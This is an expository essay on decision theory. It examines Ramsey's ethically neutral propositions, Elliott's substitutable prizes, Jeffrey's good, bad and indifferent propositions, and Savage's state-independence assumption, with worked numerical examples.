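Bradley accepts that perhaps no proposition is truly neutral, but he thinks that some clearly come close, and that an idealised theory can reasonably assume neutral ones exist. Physicists defend the assumption of frictionless surfaces in the same way, and their defence works because some real surfaces are nearly frictionless.

With Bradley's definition, though, no proposition is nearly neutral. To see how far off they all are, suppose that adding P or not-P never changes the value of a proposition by more than some amount e. With X, Y and Q as before,

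des(X) ≤ des(P and X) + e

= des(P and Q) + e

≤ des(Q) + 2e

≤ des(not-P and Q) + 3e

= des(not-P and Y) + 3e

≤ des(Y) + 4e

So X can be better than Y by at most 4e. If a puppy is worth 10 to the woman and a goldfish 0, e must be at least 2.5, a quarter of the difference. If X is the best thing she can imagine and Y the worst, and both leave P open, e must be at least a quarter of the difference in value between them. An agent for whom P is nearly neutral must therefore be nearly indifferent among all the things that leave P open.

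Choosing a duller condition doesn't help. The nonsense syllable ZOJ on the Stanford dice meant practically nothing to the students, but "ZOJ comes up and I get a puppy, or it does not and I get a goldfish" is still worth 10 to the woman if ZOJ comes up and 0 if it doesn't. The entire difference comes from the prizes, so it would be just as large if the syllable meant nothing to her.

Bradley's claim about approximation is much more plausible if the condition has to be neutral only towards some things. His example is a dust storm on Mars, which he says does not influence any of his "earthly concerns". That seems right as long as those concerns don't include propositions like Q with the storm in place of the coin.

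### Limiting the outcomes

Elliott refines the test by applying it only to outcomes, meaning the things a gamble can have as prizes. In Ramsey's method, the agent compares only gambles with such prizes. If "heads and $100,000, or tails and a kick" is not one of them, it doesn't matter that heads changes its value.

The answer now depends on which propositions are on the list of outcomes. Elliott expects a list of highly specific outcomes to be short enough, compared with the list of all propositions, to exclude the troublesome ones. But specificity is not enough. Each of Ramsey's near-worlds settles everything except P, which leaves two complete worlds possible. The proposition that the actual world is either w or v also leaves only two, even if the coin lands heads and the agent gets $100,000 in w, while it lands tails and she gets a kick in v. A near-world differs from this proposition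 because its two worlds are alike apart from P, and Ramsey relied on atomism to say what "alike" means. Without atomism, something else has to determine what counts as an outcome.

*Decision and Theories in Ramsey's Philosophy*, a dissertation by Rushing (2023), proposes something that could. Rushing tries to reconstruct the decision theory that Ramsey might have written had he lived to revise "Truth and Probability". He replaces Wittgenstein's atomic propositions with propositions that can always be divided into more detailed ones, so there are no simplest facts and no complete worlds. He then singles out a partition that the agent cares about intrinsically. A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. For the woman, it might consist of having a puppy, having some other pet and having none.

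If the outcomes are the possibilities in the partition, the troublesome disjunction is not an outcome, because it combines parts of two possibilities. A coin toss that leaves every possibility open will also be neutral, provided that nothing else affects how good each one is for the agent. Because the list of possibilities comes from what she cares about, this approach gives a reason for its choice of outcomes, which Elliott's refinement does not. But it assumes that her concerns form such a list. If she likes dogs only in dry weather, "having a puppy" has to be split into two possibilities, and the list grows with every such interaction.

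Elliott objects that, even with a suitable list, Ramsey gives little reason to believe that a given person has any neutral propositions, let alone one of probability 1/2. Rationality doesn't require a person to have them, and their existence doesn't follow from the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Ramsey's procedure for measuring degrees of belief may therefore not apply to most people. The problem is worse if, like Ramsey, one also uses the procedure to explain what degrees of belief are. A person who cared a little about every possible condition would then have no degrees of belief at all, which is hard to accept, since she might still be more confident of rain than of snow.

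### Neutrality towards a few outcomes at a time

Ramsey's method works even if P is ethically neutral only with respect to the outcomes being compared. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Ramsey shows that the swap test involves only two outcomes, each combined once with P and once with not-P. Comparing two differences in value involves four outcomes.

Sobel therefore suggested replacing Ramsey's first axiom, which requires a single proposition that is neutral towards everything. In Sobel's version, for every four worlds there is some proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2 and that is ethically neutral with respect to each of those four, so different comparisons can use different propositions.

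The difference appears if one of the prizes is a ticket that pays £100 if a certain coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The observer can't use the coin as a condition here, because the ticket's value depends on how it lands. But he can throw a die instead and offer gambles on an odd number, since the ticket is worth the same whether the die comes up odd or even. He can still use the coin for comparisons that do not involve the ticket. The same method works for Elliott's disjunction about $100,000 and the kick, since it behaves like a ticket on the coin.

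Comparisons made with different conditions still have to be consistent. Suppose the observer finds with a coin that the step from kitten to puppy equals the step from goldfish to rabbit, and with a die that the step from goldfish to rabbit equals the step from snail to newt. He needs to conclude that the step from kitten to puppy equals the step from snail to newt, although he may have to check this with a third condition. Ramsey's axiom that equal differences are transitive already covers such comparisons, but the method relies more heavily on it when no single condition works for all of them.

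Elliott objects that relative neutrality still needs a definition that makes the new axiom plausible, and that Sobel's own definition presupposes logical atomism. Sobel needed that assumption because he applies the idea to whole worlds. A whole world already settles whether P is true, so he has to say which other world is "the same outcome" with P reversed. This problem hardly arises for ordinary prizes. "A puppy" leaves the coin toss open, so the observer can ask whether the woman would rather have a puppy with heads or a puppy with tails. Relative neutrality seems to be the right notion for an experimenter with a short list of prizes, like the one at Stanford, but it doesn't by itself give Ramsey a theory that covers everything a person might want.

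### Measuring belief without a neutral condition

Elliott's solution does not use neutral conditions. It extends Ramsey's remedy for measuring belief in a proposition such as rain, in which the description of each prize already includes the weather.

The swap test seemed to rule this out, because it needs each prize on both sides of the condition. Elliott observes that the prizes on the two sides only have to be equally good, not identical. Suppose the woman's values are as follows.

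| | Rainy day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 8 to her | puppy | kitten |
| Worth 0 to her | hamster | goldfish |

The observer offers her these gambles:

- a puppy if it rains, a goldfish if it is dry
- a hamster if it rains, a kitten if it is dry

If p is her degree of belief in rain, the puppy gamble is worth 8p and the kitten gamble is worth 8(1 − p), so she is indifferent between them only if p = 1/2. The same holds if any two different values replace 8 and 0. The reasoning is Ramsey's, except that no prize appears twice. Rain is not ethically neutral for her, because a puppy is worth 8 to her in the rain but would be worth 10 on a dry day.

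The observer can find suitable prizes by asking her to rank them, without knowing how strongly she believes in rain. He can compare differences in value the same way. Wherever Ramsey would use the same prize for a condition being true or false, Elliott substitutes an equally good prize that already includes the condition being true or false, as required. The two gambles being compared can have different conditions, as long as she believes each condition to degree 1/2.

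In place of Ramsey's first axiom, Elliott has to assume that there are enough equally good alternatives. For any two worlds w and v, there must be a proposition P of probability 1/2, a world exactly as good as w in which P is true, and a world exactly as good as v in which P is false. So every level of value contains at least two worlds, and some proposition of probability 1/2 is true in one and false in the other.

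To make this plausible, Elliott imagines a world much like ours in which someone long ago and far away tossed a fair coin that landed heads. Nobody bet on it or paid attention, and it had no significant effect on history. For most people, a world that is essentially the same except that the coin landed tails is exactly as good. It does not matter if the same toss is important in other worlds. If someone's life depends on it in one of them, the observer can usually find another even-chance event there, or look for a different pair of equally good worlds.

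This is a much weaker assumption than neutrality. It implies that, for some level of value, there is a proposition P such that "the world is at this level of value" is as good with P as with not-P. Elliott calls such a proposition ethically substitutable. An agent can still care very much about it. For the woman, rain is substitutable at the level of 8 because a change of pet can make up for a change in the weather, even though she is not indifferent to rain. The assumption resembles Bradley's assumption that in some circumstances rain would be as good as anything else one could name.

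It could still be false. A person might value one world, perhaps the best, differently from every other, or each even-chance event might happen in either all or none of the worlds at some level of value. Elliott expects such cases to be rare. Where they occur, the order of some differences in value would be undefined. He thinks a weaker theorem is probably available that leaves certain values and degrees of belief unspecified or confined to a range.

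The theorem also proves less about belief than Ramsey wanted. Its main axioms allow someone to believe "rain and wind tomorrow" more strongly than "rain tomorrow", which violates the laws of probability. Elliott gives an extra condition that excludes this and another that makes the degrees of belief in P and not-P add up to 1. He doubts that any natural condition stated only in terms of simple gambles would make degrees of belief add up as probabilities do in general. He regards this as an advantage, because ordinary people's degrees of belief probably do not obey all the laws of probability. But Ramsey wanted to show that those laws are the logic of partial belief, and the theorem does not show this because it permits degrees of belief that break them.

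The original theorem also requires infinitely many outcomes, because every gamble must have an outcome exactly as good as itself. Elliott takes the outcomes to be complete worlds for simplicity, and concedes that nobody could describe or even conceive of one in full. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) gives a version with a finite set of outcomes, which can be ordinary propositions instead of complete worlds. A gamble can now match either an outcome or an even-chance gamble between two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't need an outcome at every value in between.

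The later version also makes clear that the basic formula for the gamble "X if P, Y if not-P" requires only that the agent rank X level with "P and X", and Y level with "not-P and Y". It makes no difference how she would value X if P were false, because the gamble never yields X in that case. A prize that already includes its condition meets this requirement automatically. The observer instead has the practical task of finding, for each prize that comes with rain, one that comes with a dry day and that she considers exactly as good.

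## Good, bad and indifferent propositions in Jeffrey's theory

Elliott's method, like Ramsey's, requires a person to compare gambles, and a gamble may tie a prize to a condition that doesn't affect it. Jeffrey objected to this, and his theory has no gambles. The agent ranks propositions and combines them only with "and", "or" and "not". An observer can then compare some of her degrees of belief without a neutral condition. The theory has its own definition of an indifferent proposition, which is far less demanding than ethical neutrality.

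### Ranking propositions by how welcome they would be

An agent in Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions by how much she would welcome their truth. In the later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey notes that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you can't affect the weather. The same ranking includes acts. "I go round by the yard" is a proposition like "tomorrow will be sunny", except that the agent can make it true.

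Most propositions can be true in better and worse ways. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends, during which the swimmer may or may not get cramp. The desirability of the swim is the average of the desirabilities of these two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is if she swims. In general, for any incompatible propositions A and B that are not both certain to be false,

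des(A or B) = (P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

This is the desirability axiom. Say the swimmer gives probability 0.27 to a swim without cramp, which is worth 10 to her, and 0.03 to a swim with cramp, which is worth −20. Then

des(swim) = (0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × (−20)) / 0.30 = 7

The figure of −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who axiomatized the theory, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way without end. If so, there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. If the swimmer hears that the water is unusually cold, which makes cramp more likely, the swim becomes less desirable, even though she likes swimming and dislikes cramp as much as before.

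### Good, bad and indifferent

Let T be a proposition that cannot be false, such as "I swim or I do not". Nobody would welcome or regret the news that T is true, so Jeffrey sets des(T) at 0. For any proposition A, "A or not-A" is T, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. The desirability axiom therefore gives

P(A) × des(A) + P(not-A) × des(not-A) = des(T) = 0

and, provided that the agent is not certain either way about A,

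des(not-A) = −(P(A) / P(not-A)) × des(A)

The swimmer gives probability 0.3 to the swim, which is worth 7 to her, so not swimming is worth −(0.3/0.7) × 7 = −3. If A is good news, not-A is bad news, and the more confident she is of A, the worse the news of not-A is.

Suppose instead that she ranks A level with not-A, so that both have the same desirability, v. The left side of the first equation is then P(A) × v + P(not-A) × v, which equals v, so v must be 0 and both propositions rank level with T. This doesn't depend on giving T the value 0. If Jeffrey had given T the value 50, A and not-A would each have desirability 50.

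Every proposition about which the agent is uncertain therefore falls into one of three classes, which supply the title of a section in *The Logic of Decision*, "'Good,' 'Bad,' 'Indifferent'":

- A is good if it ranks above not-A, so that des(A) is above 0.
- A is bad if it ranks below not-A, so that des(A) is below 0.
- A is indifferent if it ranks level with not-A, so that des(A) is 0.

This 0 means indifference because it marks T's place in the ranking, whereas the 0 on the scale for parcel deliveries is arbitrary.

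In *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses the fallacy of inferring that someone who prefers A to B must prefer not-B to not-A. The formula for not-A also explains why this inference fails. His counterexample is a person who would rather be dead tomorrow than dishonoured today. She gives death a probability of 0.66 and dishonour 0.34. With T at 0, Jeffrey's figures put death at about −2.1 and dishonour at about −5.6. But the news that she will live is worth (0.66/0.34) × 2.1, or about 4.1, while the news that she will keep her honour is worth (0.34/0.66) × 5.6, or about 2.9. She considers death the lesser evil, yet she would be gladder to hear that she will escape it, because she thinks death more likely.

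### What an agent cares about

The philosopher Allan Gibbard says an agent cares about a proposition X when the agent is not indifferent between X and not-X, so the propositions an agent does not care about are exactly Jeffrey's indifferent ones. Gibbard wanted to adapt Savage's theory so that it measures what acts bring about. He therefore required each state of the world to settle, for every act and every X the agent cares about, whether X would be true if the agent performed the act. Joyce describes this proposal in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a 1999 book.

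Not caring about P in this sense is much weaker than finding P ethically neutral. Bradley's definition of neutrality covers every proposition that leaves P open, including T. Since "P and T" is equivalent to P, a neutral P must rank level with T and with not-P. Jeffrey's definition requires only this. If an agent has any interesting preferences, no contingent proposition can meet Bradley's full requirement, but many can meet this one instance of it.

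Some of them are things the agent cares about a great deal in the ordinary sense. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.1 to getting a puppy tomorrow without having her car stolen, which is worth 10 to her, and 0.02 to losing the car without getting a puppy, which is worth −50. The proposition that exactly one of these things will happen is worth

(0.1 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50)) / 0.12 = 0

She is indifferent to it because the good and the bad cancel out, but she would be very anxious to know which it was. The hall light was a milder case, since the value it added to a late delivery cancelled out the value it took from a punctual one.

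Conversely, a proposition can be neutral in Ramsey's original sense without being indifferent in Jeffrey's. Suppose a courier does not mind whether the hall is lit, but the light is usually on when the caretaker is in, and the caretaker helps her deliver on time. She gives a punctual delivery probability 0.9 if the light is on and 0.5 if it is off. If a punctual parcel is worth 6 and a late one 0, a lit hall is worth 5.4 and a dark one 3. Two worlds that differ only in the light are equally good for her, so the proposition that the light is on is neutral in Ramsey's sense. It is still good news in Jeffrey's theory, because his definition covers everything she would expect on learning that the light is on, including things the light does not cause.

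Gibbard's requirement applies to combinations as well as single propositions, which partly makes up for the weakness of "cares about". An agent that is indifferent to the light but dislikes late deliveries still cares about "the parcel is late and the light is on", so the states must settle whether that proposition is true. But the agent also cares about "the parcel is late and a coin in Peru lands heads", which is bad news simply because lateness is. So whenever the parcel is late, the states must also settle how the coin lands, although the coin makes the delay no better or worse.

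### Averaging and impartiality

The desirability axiom assumes that the agent already has probabilities and desirabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses conditions on the ranking alone that guarantee that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist. The ranking has to be complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. It also has to satisfy two axioms particular to this theory.

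The axiom of averaging applies to two incompatible propositions, A and B. If the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she ranks A and B equally, she must rank "A or B" equally with them. For example, if she would rather hear that she is getting a puppy than a kitten, the news that she is getting one or the other should be less welcome than news of a puppy and more welcome than news of a kitten. Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom of other theories, which covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, A and B combine only in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

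Averaging excludes propositions with probability zero, because if B had probability zero, "A or B" would be worth exactly as much as A, and its value would not lie strictly between those of A and B. Bolker therefore leaves such propositions out of the ranking. For the courier who is certain that the bulb is dead, "the hall light is on" then has no rank, so she is not indifferent to it in Jeffrey's sense. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider this a serious drawback, because events of probability zero matter in game theory and when an agent makes decisions over time.

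The axiom of impartiality makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose a woman's brother is bringing her a pet, and she ranks a kitten and a parrot level, at 4, and a puppy higher, at 10. An observer wants to know whether she thinks the kitten or the parrot more likely. He asks which she would rather hear: that the pet is "a kitten or a puppy", or that it is "a parrot or a puppy". If she gives the kitten probability 0.1, the parrot 0.2 and the puppy 0.1, then

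des(kitten or puppy) = (0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 7

des(parrot or puppy) = (0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.3 = 6

She prefers the first because the less likely alternative to the puppy leaves the puppy with a better chance. More generally, let A and B have the same desirability v, and let C be incompatible with both and have a different desirability w. Then

des(A or C) − v = P(C) × (w − v) / (P(A) + P(C))

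The same equation holds with B in place of A, so "A or C" and "B or C" are ranked equally exactly when P(A) = P(B). Impartiality requires that if they are ranked equally for one suitable C, they are ranked equally for every suitable C.

The test uses no neutral condition. The woman may care very much about all three pets, as long as she ranks two of them equally and the third differently. Elliott's equally good prizes for rainy and dry days serve a similar purpose, but his observer still has to offer her gambles, whereas in this test she compares pieces of news she might really get.

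Impartiality is harder to justify as a requirement of reason. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an argument for it. If two equally ranked propositions remain equally ranked when each is joined by "or" to the same better proposition, they must be equally probable, and they should then remain equally ranked when each is joined to any other proposition. As Broome observes, this argument already assumes that the value of a disjunction is a weighted average, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's corresponding axiom has the same defect. At a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". He seems right about its mathematical role, but the theory still doesn't require the woman to imagine that a coin controls her brother's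 choice of pet.

### One ranking, many probabilities

Impartiality compares the probabilities of propositions only if they rank level. It does not fix how likely the puppy is compared with the kitten, and as a result the agent's ranking does not determine a single set of probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli state exactly how much freedom remains. With T at 0, the pair P' and des' represents the same ranking as P and des if and only if there are constants a and c, with a above 0, such that for every proposition A

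P'(A) = P(A) × (c × des(A) + 1)

des'(A) = a × des(A) / (c × des(A) + 1)

where c × des(A) + 1 must be positive for every A in the ranking. The constant a only changes the unit of desirability, so let it be 1. Suppose that P(A) = 0.5, des(A) = 2 and c = 0.1. Then

P'(A) = 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 1) = 0.6

and des'(A) is 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Not-A, which was worth −2, falls in probability to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and is now worth −2.5. If every proposition has a desirability between −10 and 10, c can also be −0.1, which makes A less likely than not-A.

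| | c = −0.1 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Desirability of A | 2.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Probability of not-A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Desirability of not-A | −1.67 | −2 | −2.5 |

In each column, A's probability times its desirability is 1, and the same product for not-A is −1. The transformation makes good propositions more probable and less desirable, or the reverse, but keeps these products the same. Both the probabilities and the products add up over incompatible propositions, so the new probabilities still obey the laws of probability and the desirability axiom still holds. The order also stays the same, because x/(cx + 1) rises with x as long as cx + 1 is positive.

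An agent who doubts that A will happen but would be delighted by it may therefore rank all propositions in the same order as one who expects A and would be only mildly pleased. Ramsey's observer could tell them apart by seeing which each prefers, a gamble on A or a gamble for the same prizes on a condition of known probability. Broome reports that, according to Bolker and Jeffrey, other theories determine more about an agent's beliefs and desires because they use preferences among more things, including gambles that may be causally impossible.

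Indifferent propositions escape this ambiguity. If des(A) = 0, then

P'(A) = P(A) × (c × 0 + 1) = P(A)

so A has the same probability in every representation. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of all propositions at a given level by the same factor. If the woman's kitten and parrot are worth 4 on a scale with T at 0, setting c to 0.1 raises their probabilities from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.14 and 0.28, and the parrot remains twice as likely. At this level the ranking fixes only the ratio. But T has a probability of 1 in every representation, and it ranks level with the indifferent propositions, so there the ratios determine actual numbers.

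An observer could use a die to find such a number. Suppose that each of the six results is indifferent for the woman. He asks her to compare "it lands one, or it lands three and my brother brings a puppy" with "it lands two, or it lands three and my brother brings a puppy". If she ranks them equally, she thinks one and two are equally likely. If similar comparisons show that she thinks all six results are equally likely, her probability for each must be 1/6. She does not have to believe that the die influences her brother, and the results do not have to be ethically neutral.

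In Broome's paper, indifferent propositions also limit how much people can disagree. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone has coherent preferences, and society's preferences are coherent and respect unanimous ones, then society's utility can be the sum of individual utilities. In theories like Savage's, the same assumptions require everyone to agree on every probability. Broome shows that in Jeffrey's theory, with a mild assumption that people's preferences are partly independent, Harsanyi's assumptions require agreement only about the probabilities of propositions to which everyone is indifferent. Harsanyi's conclusion can then fail. To recover it, Broome has to assume that everyone's preferences are unbounded and that, at every level of each person's ranking, there is a proposition that nobody else cares about.

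Unbounded preferences remove the ambiguity because c must be 0 for an agent whose desirabilities have no limit in either direction. If c is 0.1, nothing can be as bad as −10, and if c is −0.1, nothing can be as good as 10. Mongin and Baccelli find the unboundedness condition artificial and object that it concerns the numbers, not the preferences that the numbers are supposed to represent. Broome also doubts that anyone has given an intuitive account of what such preferences would be like.

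Joyce has proposed starting from two rankings of propositions, one by desirability and one by likelihood, which together can fix the probabilities. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) maintains that the lack of uniqueness "can be finessed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does not think that reasonable conditions on preference should be enough to determine belief. Mongin and Baccelli reply that this abandons the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. That is a considerable loss for an observer who has only preferences to go on. The lack of uniqueness does not affect the division into good, bad and indifferent propositions. Since c × des(A) + 1 is always positive, des'(A) has the same sign as des(A), and a proposition stays in its class in every representation.

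### Whether certainty produces indifference

Savage suggested to Jeffrey that des(A) measures news value, or how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. This explains why beliefs affect desirability and why T is worth 0. But it also implies that a proposition loses its desirability as the agent becomes certain of it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) gives the example of surviving the day. Learning that they will survive would hardly be news to most people, but learning that they won't would be terrible news.

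Suppose that survival is better than death by 1,000 for somebody, whatever its probability. With T at 0, the desirability axiom gives these values.

| Probability of survival | des(survive) | des(die) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | −500 |
| 0.999 | 1 | −999 |

As the probability of survival approaches 1, its desirability approaches 0. The philosopher David Lewis had assumed instead that learning A does not change how desirable A is, a principle called Invariance. He used it to argue that a rational person's desire for something cannot equal her belief that it is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects the principle as incompatible with Jeffrey's theory. In support, it observes that people who would give up something to make A true would give up less, if anything, once they know that A is already true.

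Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, thinks the dispute is only about the choice of a scale. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, equally likely and worth 1 and −1, so T is worth 0. The agent then learns that she is in the worse one. If the worlds keep their values, this world is still worth −1, but now so is T, since no other possibility remains. If T stays at 0 instead, this world rises to 0. Either scale is legitimate, but no scale can keep both the values of the worlds and the value of T fixed. Schwarz compares the choice to that between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

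This seems to settle the numerical question, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* likewise attributes the change to how the numbers are scaled, not to any change in how good the worlds are relative to one another. In the table above, survival is better than death by 1,000 in both rows, so the person who is almost certain to live still cares about living.

Defining an indifferent proposition as one that ranks level with T causes a problem when the agent is certain of it. If P(A) = 1, A ranks level with T however much the agent values it, so this definition classifies everything she is certain of as indifferent. Defining an indifferent proposition as one that ranks level with its own denial avoids the problem, because not-A then has probability zero and no place in the ranking. The two definitions agree only while the agent is uncertain about A.

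Joyce's chapter raises a related difficulty about acts. An agent who has irrevocably decided on A ranks it level with T, so her preference for A seems to vanish once she acts on it. Jeffrey replied that one should distinguish her desirabilities before the decision from those after it. Joyce accepts this but finds it incomplete. Someone who is sure to go through the hall should still be able to think that going by the yard would have been better than leaving the parcel in the street, but in Jeffrey's theory she cannot compare two acts that she is certain not to perform. Joyce proposes using a kind of conditional probability that is defined even when the condition has probability zero.

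### News value as a guide to action

Because des(A) includes everything that A is evidence for, an act can rank highly for reasons that have nothing to do with its effects. In an example that Broome takes from Lewis, you and your twin each have to act nice or nasty. If both act nice, you get 5, and if both act nasty, you get 1. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other nothing. You care only about your own payoff, but you know that your twin thinks much as you do. Say that this makes you 90 per cent confident that she will act as you do. Then

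des(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

des(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

But acting nasty gets you more whatever your twin does, and your choice doesn't influence hers, so most people think you should act nasty. Such examples led to "causal" decision theories, which evaluate an act by what it would bring about. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory remains sound as a theory of how good things are. You would rightly be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice, because your twin probably would too.

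One can accept Jeffrey's account of value without choosing acts by their news value. Joyce argues that causal theorists and their opponents share a theory of value and disagree only about which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate her acts. He proves a theorem, based on Bolker's, that both sides can use. The distinction between valuing news and choosing acts matters for unrequested consequences. The courier would welcome the news that the light was on, because it suggests that the caretaker is in, but that gives her no reason to switch it on herself.

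There is a good case for using this framework instead of Savage's when the agent has to think about itself as part of the world. Savage puts acts and states in separate categories, so the agent assigns no probability to "I will go by the yard." Jeffrey describes his approach in *Decision* as a naturalistic view, in which the agent's choices and the rest of nature belong to one space of possibilities. The courier can then ask how likely she is to take the yard, or what her taking it would suggest about the gate. Savage also requires the agent to have preferences among all possible assignments of consequences to states, including an act that delivers the parcel early if the gate is locked and late if it is open. In Jeffrey's framework, the courier ranks only propositions she considers possible.

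Mongin and Baccelli object that treating acts, states and consequences alike blurs the differences between them without resolving the difficulties of Savage's definitions, and they quote Bolker's own admission that these distinctions are often useful. They also note that Bolker's theorem requires an infinitely divisible set of propositions. Versions for finite sets prove that suitable numbers exist but don't establish how far they are determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that an agent who ranks her own acts alongside the weather views her choices from a third-person perspective, although it allows that this may make no practical difference.

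## Savage's assumption that value does not depend on the state

Jeffrey's theory usually leaves an agent's probabilities partly undetermined, whereas Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability to every event. This uniqueness depends on state-independence, the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever state of the world it occurs in. Many ordinary preferences violate this assumption, and even choices that fit it perfectly do not show that it is true.

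### Every outcome in every state

Savage calls an assignment of outcomes to states an act, and he requires the agent to rank every possible act, however odd. Suppose tomorrow will be either cold or hot, and a woman can spend the afternoon drinking hot chocolate, swimming or reading. That makes nine acts. One gives her hot chocolate if it is cold and a swim if it is hot, and another does the reverse. Three are constant acts, which give her the same outcome in either weather.

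Savage uses constant acts to define preferences among outcomes. The woman prefers hot chocolate to a swim if she would rather have hot chocolate whatever the weather than a swim whatever the weather. His third axiom requires this preference to hold within every state she does not treat as impossible. If two acts differ only on a hot day, when one gives her hot chocolate and the other a swim, she must prefer the one that gives her hot chocolate.

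Bradley objects that how much we value something does depend on the state. Hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening but sickly on a hot day, and swimming is best on hot days. Suppose the woman's values are as follows.

| | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Hot chocolate | 8 | 1 |
| Swim | 0 | 5 |

If she thinks the two kinds of weather are equally likely, having hot chocolate in either weather is worth 4.5 to her, and swimming in either weather is worth 2.5. She therefore prefers hot chocolate, and the axiom requires her to prefer it on a hot day too, even though she would much rather swim then. Her preferences are not unreasonable. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, compares the axiom to a rule that a society can prefer one thing to another only if all its members do.

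Under Savage's fourth axiom, an agent who would rather bet on E than on F for one prize must have the same preference for any other prize worth winning, so that her bets reveal the same beliefs whatever the stakes. Baccelli shows what this excludes with the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The game theorist Robert Aumann had put a version of the case to Savage in a letter. Suppose Mr Smith thinks success and failure equally likely, and would become more cautious if his wife died, so that £x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. Let E be an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives, and let F be her death.

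- A £100 prize on E is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and on F 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on E.
- A £9 prize on E is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to him, and on F 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so he bets on F.

An observer who watched a person make both bets could not tell which event that person thought more likely. Economists who study insurance often do not assume state-independence, for this kind of reason. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) reports their argument that state-dependent utilities describe insurance decisions more realistically.

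Ramsey's method needs a narrower assumption than Savage's, because it requires only a few ethically neutral conditions, such as the toss of a coin. The observer can offer "hot chocolate on a cold evening" as a prize and need only assume that the result of the toss does not change its value.

### Events on which no stake matters

Savage calls an event E null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what they give her when E occurs. His theorem assigns probability zero to every such event.

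Suppose a caretaker has set the hall light for the night, so that couriers can bet on it. Three couriers are each considering a ticket that pays £10 if the light is on. They normally value money in proportion to its amount.

- One is certain that the bulb is dead. The ticket is worth nothing to her, and neither is a ticket that pays £1,000, so "the light is on" is null for her.
- Another thinks the light as likely to be on as off and does not mind which. The ticket is worth £5 to her, so the event is not null.
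- The last also thinks the light as likely to be on as off, but no prize would matter to her if it were on. The ticket is worth nothing to her, and the event is null, although she thinks it quite likely.

Not caring whether an event happens is therefore different from treating it as impossible, and an agent's bets reveal the difference. But her bets do not distinguish an event she thinks impossible from one in which she would not care about any prize. Baccelli calls the first kind of event "cognitively" null and the second "conatively" null. His example is an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win, but considers his victory such a disaster that she would not care about any money she received after it. Her bets look like those of someone who is sure he will lose, so they would mislead anyone who used them as a forecast.

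### Two limits on what bets reveal

Bets also leave a great deal open about events that are not null. Let u(x, s) be the utility of outcome x in state s. If there are two states, an act f has expected utility

EU(f) = P(s1) × u(f(s1), s1) + P(s2) × u(f(s2), s2)

Now add a number k(s1) to the utility of everything that can happen in s1, and k(s2) to the utility of everything that can happen in s2. The new expected utility is

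EU(f) + P(s1) × k(s1) + P(s2) × k(s2)

The added terms do not depend on f, so every act gains the same amount and the agent's choices stay the same. This is why the football match did not spoil Ramsey's swap test. Tsakas (2025) observes in *Belief identification by proxy* that such additions do no harm when the aim is to measure belief.

An agent's preferences about the state itself do matter to an observer who wants to know what the agent cares about. A courier who would pay a great deal to have the hall lit makes the same bets on whether it is lit as one who is indifferent, provided that they have the same beliefs and value the prizes alike. Neither can affect the light by betting, but if they could reach the switch, their behavior would show the difference.

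The second limit concerns belief. Suppose that an agent gives each of two states probability 1/2 and that outcomes have the same utility in both. An act that yields x in s1 and y in s2 is then worth

1/2 × u(x) + 1/2 × u(y)

Another agent gives the states probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Every outcome is worth 0.75 times as much to her in s1, and 1.5 times as much in s2, as it is to the first agent. She values the same act at

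2/3 × 0.75 × u(x) + 1/3 × 1.5 × u(y) = 1/2 × u(x) + 1/2 × u(y)

The two agents value every act equally, so they make the same choices. The same construction works for any probabilities P and Q that give every state a positive probability. Tsakas combines both limits in one formula:

u'(x, s) = a(s) + b × (P(s) / Q(s)) × u(x, s)

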